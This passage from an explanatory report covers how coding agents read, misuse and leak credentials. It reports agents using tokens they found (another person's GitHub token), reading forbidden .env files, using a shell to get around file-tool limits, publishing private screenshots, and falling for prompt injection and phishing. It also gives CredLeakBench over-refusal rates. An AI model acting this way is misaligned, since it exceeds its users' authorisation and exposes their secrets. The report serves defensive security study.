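Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 affected skills leaked during normal execution, but this does not mean that all of them leaked in harmless use. Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 leaked in no more than one of the three ordinary runs, and were counted because they leaked a credential when processing hostile text. The other 200 leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs. They make up about 1.2 per cent of the sample and are the better measure of leakage when nobody is attacking.

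In this large sample, 3.1 per cent of SkillsMP skills were affected, with a margin of error under one percentage point, which implies roughly 5,200 affected skills in the whole marketplace. Other marketplaces may have different rules and programmers, so this rate may not apply to them. The sample also doesn't show how many users were affected, because each skill counts once regardless of how many people have installed it. The test runs used fake credentials, so they show that a skill would expose a real key, but not that any user lost one.

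The estimate may well be low, because the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could miss a credential that a script copied into another variable before printing it. The same leak can happen outside the marketplace. Any harness that returns printed output to the model will also return a printed password, even from a script that a company wrote for its own use.

Leaks like these are hard to undo once other people have copied a project. After the researchers reported the problems, SkillsMP removed all the malicious skills, and programmers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases where they had written credentials into a skill. But the deleted credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies, which don't update when the original does.

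### How often agents read secrets during harmless tasks

The skills study measures faults in scripts. There is much less evidence on how often an agent opens a secret file on its own when the task doesn't call for it.

The most direct test is informal and more than a year old. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) put realistic fake secrets in six open-source projects, where the real ones would go. He then gave Codex and Claude Code a series of tasks and recorded everything they sent to their providers. He counted a secret as leaked if it appeared in that traffic. Since a harness sends whatever the agent reads to the provider, this is a count of the secrets that entered the context window.

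When Roleke asked for help setting up a project, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. This isn't very surprising, since setting up a project involves its configuration. When he then asked the agents to add a small feature, or to make up their own task and carry it out, they sent fewer secrets, but seldom none. When they made up their own task, two agents sent no secrets from one project, but every agent sent at least one from each of the other five.

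When Roleke repeated the set-up task and told the agents not to leak any secrets, GPT-5 sent fewer than before, but Claude sent more. That instruction is ambiguous, since an agent could reasonably take "leak" to mean publishing a secret, not opening a file on the user's own machine. The last test is stronger evidence because its instruction was clearer. Roleke asked for a small feature and told the agents never to open his `.env` or `.yml` configuration files, but they still read files he had forbidden. He guesses that they lose track of the instruction partway through the task.

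Roleke sells a product that intercepts secrets before they reach model providers, and his sample of six projects is too small to give a reliable rate. The models he tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are several generations old, and current ones may follow such an instruction better. His result still shows that an instruction was not a reliable safeguard for agents in late 2025.

Individual users have reported similar exposures, but their complaints don't establish how often these happen. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the company's coding agent read and displayed the secrets in a `.env` file without being asked to. The user stopped the session and began replacing the credentials. Nobody has confirmed the account.

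Such failures are to be expected, because an instruction not to read secrets is more text in the prompt, which the model takes into account along with everything else there. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* calls such a sentence in an instruction file "a preference, not enforcement". A deny rule in the harness, however, applies whatever the model requests.

Better numbers would require tests of current agents on realistic work, which researchers still lack. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey from November, lists the lack of benchmarks for leakage under realistic conditions as one of the field's gaps. It also notes that scanners examine stored files, while an agent can expose a secret in temporary output that nobody saves in a form scanners can check. The millions of keys that vendors have counted on GitHub are therefore a poor guide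 to how many pass through agents' context windows.

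## Harm without an attacker: agents that use or copy what they have read

Once an agent has read a secret, it can cause harm with no outsider involved. It may use the secret to do something its user never approved, or write it somewhere other people can read it. Misuse tends to happen when the agent gets stuck on a task and looks for a way to finish it. Copying can happen even when the task is going well, because the secret is part of the text the agent is passing on.

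### A credential as authority

A company usually controls what an agent can do by setting permissions in the harness and giving the agent accounts on the services it needs. An agent that has read a bearer credential can bypass both controls, because the credential works for anyone who has it.

Suppose the employee in the nightly job example asks the agent to get the missing orders into the reporting system before a ten o'clock meeting, instead of asking for a bug report. The agent has no account on the order database, and the employee may not have one either. But the line from the log is in the agent's context. If the harness lets the agent run commands, and the database accepts connections from that machine, the agent could log in as `report_job` and copy the orders.

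The employee might be pleased, since the account exists for this job, but nobody responsible for the database had decided to let an agent into it. The database would record a login by `report_job`, as it does every night, so an administrator who later found a mistake in the orders would have little reason to suspect an agent. Anyone who checked the agent's permissions, before or after it opened the log, would also have concluded that it couldn't touch the database.

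An agent sometimes has a legitimate reason to use a credential it has read. Testing a program, for example, often means sending the program's key to the service the key is for, which auto mode's default rules allow. The use is legitimate if the user, or the credential's owner, meant the agent to have that access, but the server can't check this. An employee who finds a colleague's password on a sticky note could also log in with it, but most employees know that finding a password doesn't give them permission to use it.

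### Agents that used credentials they found

Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it means well but does more than its user would approve. It treats this as a cause of dangerous actions separate from honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model with goals of its own. The company says overeager behavior can be hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to notice and the action looks like ordinary problem-solving.

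The agent that searched for other tokens after a login error is an example. Anthropic blocks this search because those tokens might be meant for a different task. A programmer's machine may hold a token for a test service next to one for the live service, and either could make the error go away. A login error can also mean that the permission system is working and the agent was never given access. An agent that treats the error as a fault to repair will then try to get around a deliberate restriction.

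Anthropic doesn't say why another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. Perhaps a job on the cluster needed a login to download private code. The token stayed inside the company, but anyone who could read it on the cluster could act on GitHub as that engineer, within the token's permissions.

For more on this pattern, Anthropic refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic judged the model well aligned overall but noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". The company didn't consider the increase serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

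According to The American Bazaar, a news site, that model used a GitHub access token that was not its own in one incident, and in another used a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, to reach systems it was not supposed to access. Papirus gives more detail in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the system card. In the GitHub case, someone at Anthropic had asked for a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project. The agent wasn't logged in, so it searched the machine, found another person's token and used it. In the Slack case, the agent needed an internal knowledge base and had no tool for it, so it used a token it found on the machine to message a Slack bot.

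The GitHub case is the clearer breach because the token belonged to someone else. The Slack token was in the agent's environment, where people put tokens for programs to use, so an agent could more reasonably assume the token was meant for it.

Anthropic reported a similar pattern in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a passage quoted in the post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company wrote that the model was so reliable that staff often gave it more access and less supervision. On the rare occasions when it failed, it generally took "reckless" measures to complete a difficult task a user had set. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, includes credential harvesting among the behaviors of earlier versions and reports that the final version behaved this way far less. Training can apparently reduce the problem, but if a company gives a more reliable agent wider access,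 each remaining failure can involve more credentials.

All of these incidents come from one company, which chose the ones to publish. They show that agents sometimes use credentials they find, but not how often this happens or whether other companies' agents do it more.

The forum post *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls* describes the same kind of behavior in Google's Antigravity agent. The user had asked for a small repair to some Telegram listings and new labels on three buttons, and had allowed test messages to one internal target only. According to the post, the agent read the `.env` file, then used the tokens for the user's Telegram bots to send real requests and tried to message several chats. The user had set Antigravity to accept every action automatically. If the account is accurate, the tokens let the agent act against the user's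 instructions.

This account is one person's report, and there are reasons for caution. Someone who replied tried to reproduce the behavior with a similar project and could not. Another person noted that the date given for the incident was still about a week in the future, though that may only be a slip, since the user called the time approximate.

A harness can try to block this kind of use. Anthropic's classifier does this, but in a small test it let through about one in six real overeager actions. A simpler safeguard is for the agent to stop and ask. The employee could then find out whether anyone minds the agent using `report_job`, though this might mean missing the ten o'clock meeting.

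### Where the copies go

An agent that never misuses a password can still spread it. Much of an agent's work consists of moving text from one place to another, and it may quote, summarise or reuse the part that contains the secret. The password from the nightly job could end up in any of these places:

| Place | How the password could get there | Who could then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code | The agent writes a script to test the connection and includes the full database address. | Anyone with access to the folder |
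| A commit | The agent saves the script to the project's history along with its other changes. | Anyone who can copy the project |
| A pull request or bug report | The agent quotes the line from the log as evidence. | Anyone who can open the page or who gets it by email |
| Another log | The test script prints the address when the connection fails again. | Anyone who reads that log, including the next agent |
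| The transcript | The harness records the tool result. | Anyone who can read the user's files |
| Saved memory | The agent writes a note on how to reach the database. | Every later session that loads the note |
| A summary | The harness compacts a long session, and the summary keeps the address as a useful detail. | The model, for the rest of the session |
| The provider's storage | The harness sends the log with each request. | The provider, for as long as it keeps the prompt |

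Apart from those in the transcript and at the provider, all of these copies depend on what the model writes, and leaving the password out can make the work harder. For example, a test script that contains the password runs the first time, but one that uses an environment variable fails until somebody sets that variable, so an agent that tries both will see the unsafe version succeed first.

Saved memory can also undo the protection that a new session gives. Some harnesses let an agent keep notes for later sessions, such as how to connect to the database if the job fails again. If the note includes the password, the next session can start with it already in context. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, advises teams to treat agents' folders, memory files and handover notes like `.env`, as places that may contain secrets.

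An agent may also publish text because that is a convenient way to share it. Anthropic describes an agent that was trying to share a script for debugging and prepared a command to post it on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of text. Anthropic wants auto mode to block such posts because the user may consider the script confidential. Posting such a script would also publish any keys in it.

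### Why clearing a session does not recall the copies

Clearing a session that contains a password empties the context window, so the model can't repeat the password in its next reply. It doesn't delete any copies that the agent or the harness has already written elsewhere, so users who clear the session may wrongly assume the password is no longer exposed.

How long each copy lasts then depends on where it is stored, such as the transcript, the provider's storage or a project's history. Somebody can edit the bug report, but the website may keep the old version and may already have emailed it to everyone who follows the project. Deleting the transcript may make cleanup harder, because the transcript is the best record of where the agent put the password.

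Old copies are dangerous because the credentials in them often still work. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories. The company, which makes a secret scanner, tested each possible credential with the service that issued it, and 543,699 still worked in July 2026. Half had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009. The scan covered only the current version of each project's main branch, so it missed secrets that remained only in a project's history.

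GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) similarly reports that more than 64 per cent of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid when it retested them in January 2026. Neither company separates leaks made by agents from leaks made by people, and many of these credentials became public before coding agents were common. But a copy made by an agent would work for just as long, unless the owner replaced the credential.

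### Passwords in saved approvals

The best-documented case of an agent's software making such copies is the settings file in which Claude Code saves approved commands. In Cornelißen's example, a developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, because the command wouldn't work without it. The permission prompt is meant as a safeguard, but when the developer permanently approves the command, Claude Code saves it in the settings file with the password included.

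Between 1 and 3 November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub for these files and found 104,185 copies. It counted a value as a real secret if it matched a service's known key format, or if it was a password or token that appeared with the address of a public server. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives a detailed account in Japanese.

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Secrets |
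|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 |
| Earlier versions of that file only | 734 |
| Other places, including shared settings files and stored transcripts | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

The figure of 426 is the total minus the other two figures. The table also resolves the conflict between the news reports. The local settings files held 1,379 secrets. InfoQ reported 1,122, which is the number of those files with at least one secret. Its figure of 1,160 secrets found elsewhere is correct and brings the total to 2,539.

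About 1.1 per cent of the public files contained a secret. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes did, compared with less than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. This makes sense because the file grows each time a user permanently approves another command, and any of those commands may contain a password.

Database passwords were the most common type of secret, accounting for 379 of the 1,379. Apiiro linked the files to 63 organisations. According to Slashdot, which quotes The Hacker News, the worst cases included an administrator's cloud key at a database company and the owner password for a database of medical records. In half of the repositories, the secret had been there for at least 217 days. IT Post reports that 211 forks (copies of a project under other accounts) contained the same secrets as the originals.

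When Claude Code first creates the file in a Git project, it tells Git on that computer to ignore it. The file can still become public, because this setting doesn't apply on other computers or to a file that somebody has already committed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued on the forum Hacker News that people must have created and committed the public files by hand. But Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file.

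Both accounts could be partly right. Once a person has committed the file, Git keeps tracking it, so a later commit by an agent can include every approval added since. The co-author line shows that Claude took part in a commit, but not who decided to include the settings file.

Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from what it saved, and said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent this, such as a basic secret scan. Cherny also recommended auto mode over saved permission rules. A reader pointed out that the same thing can happen when auto mode asks about a sensitive command, and Cherny replied, "good catch". A user had reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January after 60 days without activity.

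Apiiro, which sells security software, did not test any of the credentials, so it doesn't know how many still worked. One company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, it found that only Claude Code saves full commands in a project file by default, so this leak comes from a design flaw in one product.

Apiiro's counts also don't show how the secrets got into the commands. In Cornelißen's example, the agent took the password from a configuration file, but The Hacker News describes passwords that developers typed into commands themselves. The counts are good evidence that a harness can copy a secret to a place where its owner wouldn't think to look, but some of these secrets may never have been in a file that an agent read.

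Ordinary secret scanners miss many copies of this kind. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. One flagged 564, the other flagged 643, and 215 files got past both. Scanners are good at recognising the fixed formats of many API keys, but a password in the middle of a command can look like any other word.

### Screenshots in public repositories

Agents can also leak private information in images. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes how agents published internal screenshots while preparing code for review. Glow found more than 13,000 such images from over 300 organisations.

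Glow traces the leaks to a common request. A developer asks an agent to change something on a screen and attach before-and-after pictures so that colleagues can check the result. A person can add pictures to a pull request in a web browser, but agents usually work through text commands, which according to Glow gave them no way to attach pictures to a private pull request. Some agents instead put the pictures in a public repository, where the reviewers and everyone else could see them.

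Glow reproduced the behavior in a private project containing a version of Minesweeper. It asked Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, to change the color of a header and show the result. The agent created a new public repository for the two screenshots because, according to its recorded reasoning, images stored in the private project would appear broken to reviewers. In the passage Glow quotes, the agent doesn't consider who else might see the screenshots.

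Taking a screenshot is a read-only action because it doesn't change the program on the screen. The harm came afterwards, when the agent solved a practical problem by using its existing ability to create repositories in the developer's account. As in the search for tokens after a login error, the agent treated an obstacle that may have protected something as a purely technical problem.

In one of Glow's cases, a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees asked for a fix to a billing screen, and the published pictures showed a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week and then used it on every development task. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months from release. One agent's unsafe workaround can spread this way to colleagues' agents that never faced the original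 obstacle.

Companies had trouble noticing the leaks. In 93 per cent of cases, the pictures were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a security team that checked only the company's GitHub account would not have found them. Most secret scanners examine text, so they would also miss a password visible in a picture.

Glow recommends replacing any credentials visible in the pictures, but it doesn't say how many credentials it found, and its examples mostly involve customer data and unreleased products. Agents may not have uploaded all 13,000 images, because developers in around a third of the affected organisations were using gitshot, a small open-source tool for publishing screenshots that a person can also run without an agent. But the laboratory test shows that a current coding agent can come up with the workaround by itself.

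### Leak rates in AI-assisted commits

If agents copy secrets into code, commits made with their help might leak secrets more often. GitGuardian's data for 2025 fits this. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that 3.2 per cent of public commits that listed Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits.

This is a correlation, and several differences between the two groups could explain it. For example, people who use coding agents may have less experience, and a beginner may well publish a key without any help from an agent. GitGuardian notes that the number of active developers on public GitHub grew by a third in 2025, to nearly 22.8 million, and that many of the people now building apps with AI are not developers.

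The projects probably differ too, since a new app that calls several paid services needs more keys than a correction to a manual. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent in 2025, and people who build on those services seem especially likely to write their code with an agent.

Commit size also matters because GitGuardian's rate is per commit. An agent can write a whole program and save it as one commit, which gives a secret many more places to appear than a one-line fix. The difference might be smaller or even disappear if measured per line of code.

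The comparison could also understate the gap between commits made with and without agents. It identifies agent-assisted commits by their co-author line, which users can turn off, so the overall rate includes unlabeled commits that agents helped write. If those also leak secrets more often, they raise the overall rate and make the published gap smaller than the true one.

GitGuardian's yearly totals show little sign that agents have made leaks worse overall. Leaked secrets rose 34 per cent in 2025, but public commits rose 43 per cent, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. But agents may have made too few of those commits to affect the total much.

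Even a careful comparison of leak rates would not show where the secrets came from. The user may have pasted a key into the conversation or typed it into the file before the agent committed it. CPO Magazine's *GitGuardian Reports an 81% Surge of AI-Service Leaks* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, has "The Human Factor Remains Critical" in its subheading. Researchers would need the session transcripts to find out how many of these leaks began with a read. They could then check whether each leaked key had appeared in a tool result before the agent wrote it into the code.

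## How planted instructions turn a read into a theft

Suppose the log from the nightly job also records customers' names, and one customer has filled in the name field with a paragraph addressed to AI agents. When the employee's agent opens the log, that paragraph enters its context window along with the database password. If the agent mistakes the paragraph for a request from the employee, it may post the password where the customer can find it without connecting to the company's server.

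The customer in this example wants the password but can't access it. The agent can read the log and post to websites, but has no reason of its own to give the password away. Prompt injection lets the customer use the agent's access by planting instructions in text the agent reads, so an agent that never reads outsiders' text can't pick up their instructions.

The instruction and the secret can also come from different places. An agent may read planted instructions on a web page and follow them by opening a settings file that holds a secret. Whoever planted the instructions has then chosen what the agent reads, and a harness that allows every read will not block this one.

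### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. No check failed, because the user had permission to run the compiler and the compiler had permission to write to the folder.

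An agent with its user's access is in a similar position whenever it reads a stranger's text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what anyone has authorised it to do there. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

Hardy's compiler could have used the user's own permissions for any file the user named, since it received the name directly from the user. This fix is harder to apply to an agent, because a model has no equally dependable way to tell who wrote each sentence in its context window.

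Harnesses label text as coming from the user or a tool, but models don't always follow these labels. In June 2026, Simon Willison summarised research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style. Rewording the attacks in their dataset in ways a human reader would hardly notice cut the average success rate from 61 per cent to 10 per cent. The researchers expect defenders to keep fixing one attack after another until models can properly tell where text comes from.

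### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an agent is open to this kind of theft when it can reach private data, takes in text that an outsider may have written, and has some way of sending the data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three has nothing worth stealing, never receives the attacker's instructions, or can't send the data to the attacker.

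Researchers had by then demonstrated such thefts in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. According to Willison, the vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. He was more worried about people who connect tools from several sources to one agent, because no vendor is responsible for the combination. A single email tool can supply both private data and a stranger's instructions, and if it can also send email, it supplies the third thing a theft needs, a way to get the data out.

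Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. The two lists look alike but differ in several ways:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
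| What it can reach | Private data | [B] Sensitive systems or private data |
| What it can do | Communicate externally | [C] Change state or communicate externally |
| Harm covered | Theft of data | The most serious results of prompt injection, including theft |
| Applies to | The tools an agent has | One session, with a fresh context window for the next |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require supervision, such as human approval |

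The biggest difference between the trifecta and the Rule of Two is that the rule also covers actions that "change state". If planted text gets an agent to wipe a database, the rule applies but the trifecta doesn't, because no data has left the company. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change for this reason and called the rule the best practical advice then available.

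Under the rule, the company could run the nightly job if it removed outsiders' text from the log before the agent opened it, kept the agent away from logs that contain credentials, or had someone approve each bug report before the agent posted it.

To choose between them, however, the company has to know which properties its agent has. The employee could reasonably have described this agent as [AC], since it read a log with customers' names in it and could post to websites, but nobody had given it a credential. The log contained one, though, and a secret in a tool result can add [B] mid-session without anyone deciding to add it.

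Meta allows an agent to switch arrangements during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works when the switch is planned, but to react to a password in a log, the harness would have to detect the password.

Meta acknowledges that the exception for supervised agents has a weakness, because users may confirm a warning without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They may have taken less care than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Even so, few companies should rely on approval alone to protect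 a password.

### A workflow key that the file-reading tool could reach

In June 2026, Microsoft published the clearest public case of a read that exposes a credential. It concerns the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub Actions, the automated build service. Projects use it to review proposed changes or sort bug reports. On a public project, a stranger can write a bug report, and the text goes into the agent's prompt. The machine that runs the agent often holds secrets, such as the project's Anthropic API key, cloud credentials or the token for publishing new releases.

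Anthropic had anticipated the danger from shell commands. The harness could run them in a sandbox with secrets removed from their environment variables, and did so automatically when people without write access to the project could trigger the agent. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main Claude Code process, which still had all its environment variables.

Linux lets a program read its own environment variables as if they were a file. When the agent opened that file with its file-reading tool, the tool returned the Anthropic key, and the harness passed it to the model like any other tool result. The read changed nothing on the machine. The file-reading tool had looser limits than the tool that could do damage, which would make sense if reading were harmless.

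In its own lab, Microsoft planted instructions in the kind of text that outsiders can submit, and the agent read the key. An altered form of the key then got past GitHub's secret scanner. Depending on how a project had set up its workflow, the key could leave through routes such as web requests, comments on the bug report or, with one optional setting, the build log.

Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in Claude Code version 2.1.128, by blocking the file-reading tool from opening a number of sensitive system files. According to Microsoft, the tool still runs outside the sandbox. A key in an ordinary settings file would therefore need some other protection.

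Microsoft doesn't report that anyone stole a key this way. It owns GitHub, whose Copilot agent competes with Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though Anthropic's fix confirms that the flaw was real. An AI model found nothing in an hour of automated testing, and Microsoft's researchers succeeded only after they gave the model the Action's source code and directed its search.

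A few months earlier, the security company PromptArmor had found the reverse of Claude Code's gap in Google's Antigravity, which restricted its file tools but not its shell. According to Willison, the file tools refused to open files that Git ignores, which normally include `.env`. After reading a planted web page and meeting this refusal, the agent used a shell command to read `.env` and sent the cloud credentials in it to an outside site. In both products, restricting one tool did not protect the secret because another tool could still read it.

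#### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft began its research after seeing attempted injections in public projects that used agents from several vendors. In one, someone disguised the instructions as a feature request on a copy of a large documentation project. The project's agent followed them and proposed a change that would have stolen login tokens from visitors to the documentation site. The change would have taken effect only once a person or an automated process had accepted it. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the attack on the copy before trying it elsewhere.

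That agent could have caused thefts from other people without reading any secret. It took instructions from strangers (property [A]) and could propose changes (property [C]). Meta might answer that the project's code was itself a sensitive system. Even so, a company that counts only the secrets an agent can reach can miss this kind of harm.

At least one attack on a project with such a workflow succeeded. In March 2026, Willison described a report by the researcher Adnan Khan on Cline, an open-source coding agent whose developers used Claude Code to sort bug reports. The sorting workflow had no access to the token for publishing releases, but it shared stored files with a workflow that did, and Khan showed that an attacker could use planted text in a bug report to get from the first workflow to the second. Cline's developers didn't act on the report promptly, and an anonymous attacker published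 an unauthorised version of the program. This version did little harm because the attacker had only made it install another agent. The token never had to enter the agent's context window, so the case illustrates the danger of what an injected agent can reach more than the danger of what it reads.

Microsoft advises projects to apply the Rule of Two, give each workflow its own key with the fewest possible permissions, and follow the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which separates untrusted text from the place where actions run. GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in late June 2026. On 8 July, Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Les garde-fous de GitHub ne fonctionnaient pas comme prévu »*, reported that researchers had extracted data from private repositories without logging in, by tricking the agent that answered bug reports.

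### A web page and a phishing email

This kind of attack doesn't require a public project. In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI published a test of Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, in which the user asked the agent to read a single web page. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the contents of a file of production passwords and keys reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. The agent was running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval.

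One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Copilot CLI can choose the model automatically, and according to Adversa, the user then doesn't see which one it chose. A company could therefore test its agent with one model, find it safe and later run it with another.

GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. It told the news site The Register that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. This is partly reasonable, since no vendor can vouch for every page on the web. But reading web pages is an ordinary part of programming, and a user can't judge a page by instructions hidden in it. GitHub's position makes the user responsible for what the agent reads and for any secrets it can reach at the time, though few users could say what those secrets are.

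Planted text can also reach the agent through its user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

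Those 25 runs all used one prompt, so they don't measure how often phishing succeeds in general. But they show how little the agent resisted when the instructions came from its user. Anthropic says that its defences inside the model look for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Only limits outside the model would have helped, either on the files the agent could read or on where it could send data.

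Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection. In the more common, indirect kind, the agent comes across the instructions by itself. A company can easily misapply the Rule of Two here by treating everything its employees type as trusted, even though they may have pasted it from an email.

After the exercise, employees shared the prompt that had worked in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company added a marker to the conversation so it would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

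### CredLeakBench and deceptive login pages

The attacks so far contain an instruction that a filter could in principle recognise, but a fake login page can steal a password without one. It has a password box, as a real page does, and an agent trying to log in may fill it in. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do so.

The researchers, at the University of Central Florida, invented 15 services, including banks, shops and government offices, and built web pages for them in a simulator. They gave each agent fake account details and tools for opening pages and submitting forms. The agents worked in two main settings:

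- In the directed setting, the user gave an address and asked the agent to log in. Half of the 512 scenarios led to deceptive pages.
- In the autonomous setting, the user asked the agent to deal with an inbox and didn't mention logging in. Half of the 256 scenarios contained a phishing message.

Each deceptive scenario had a genuine counterpart for the same service, so an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything. The leak rate is the share of deceptive runs in which the agent submitted any of the fake account details. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine runs in which it submitted no form. Ahmed and colleagues checked what the pages had received, since an agent's account of its actions may be wrong.

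| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
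| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Most of the figures are averages over three runs. For Llama, all but the first are averages of the paper's results for each kind of safety guidance.

Every model leaked in both settings. They leaked much less when nobody had asked them to log in, but they also did much less of the genuine work. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, leaked in fewer than 2 per cent of the autonomous phishing runs and submitted nothing in 88 per cent of the genuine ones.

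"False refusal" is too harsh a label for some of these cases. An agent that reads an email about an unpaid bill and sensibly asks its user before logging in is counted as refusing because it submitted no form. In a separate test on 768 phishing messages about real pending tasks, Opus 4.8 flagged the message in 722 cases and leaked in none. A user might be content with that result, even though the pending tasks would remain undone.

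The leak rates in the directed setting also include passwords sent over unencrypted connections, which is careless, but many readers would not call it falling for a fake site. The researchers used eight kinds of deception, among them misspelled addresses and look-alike letters. The one that caught the most agents was a page at the correct address without encryption, where anyone on the network path could read the password. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted details to 87.5 per cent of those pages but only about 10 per cent of the other deceptive pages, and the unencrypted pages account for more than half of its leaks.

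When the user's request sounded wary, the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1 per cent of autonomous phishing runs, but they also completed at most 4.2 per cent of the genuine tasks. Giving agents the official addresses and telling them to compare them worked better. In the directed setting, this cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9 to 22.4 per cent and its false refusals from 25 to 1.6 per cent. General safety advice barely changed the model's leak rate, which suggests that its main problem was having no official address to check against.

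CredLeakBench gives the agent the account details at the start, so it measures what can happen to a secret already in the context, not how often agents go looking for secrets. No one has to tell the agent to disobey its user, and a scanner that looks for planted commands could pass all of these pages.

### The objection that injection is nearly solved

Companies have worked hard to train models to ignore planted instructions, and the results have improved. If the attacks now almost never succeed, an agent could read a log or a web page with little risk, and unchecked reads would be easier to justify.

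The best evidence for this is an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios in which an agent met planted instructions while doing a task, with ten attempts at each. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could hurt the user, such as leaking sensitive data. Anthropic has also published results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, on a different benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The two sets of attacks differ, so the first four rows of this table can't be compared directly with the last two:

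| Model and mode | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 720 for each model | None |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks off | Same scenarios | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 720 | 19.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | One | About 0.1% |
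| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | 100, adapted after each failure | About 5–6% |

The Claude models' result is impressive, but it seems to come mostly from the models themselves. Even with permission checks off, almost none of the attacks worked on them, so auto mode had very little to catch. The test is therefore better evidence about the models' training than about the classifier that reviews their actions.

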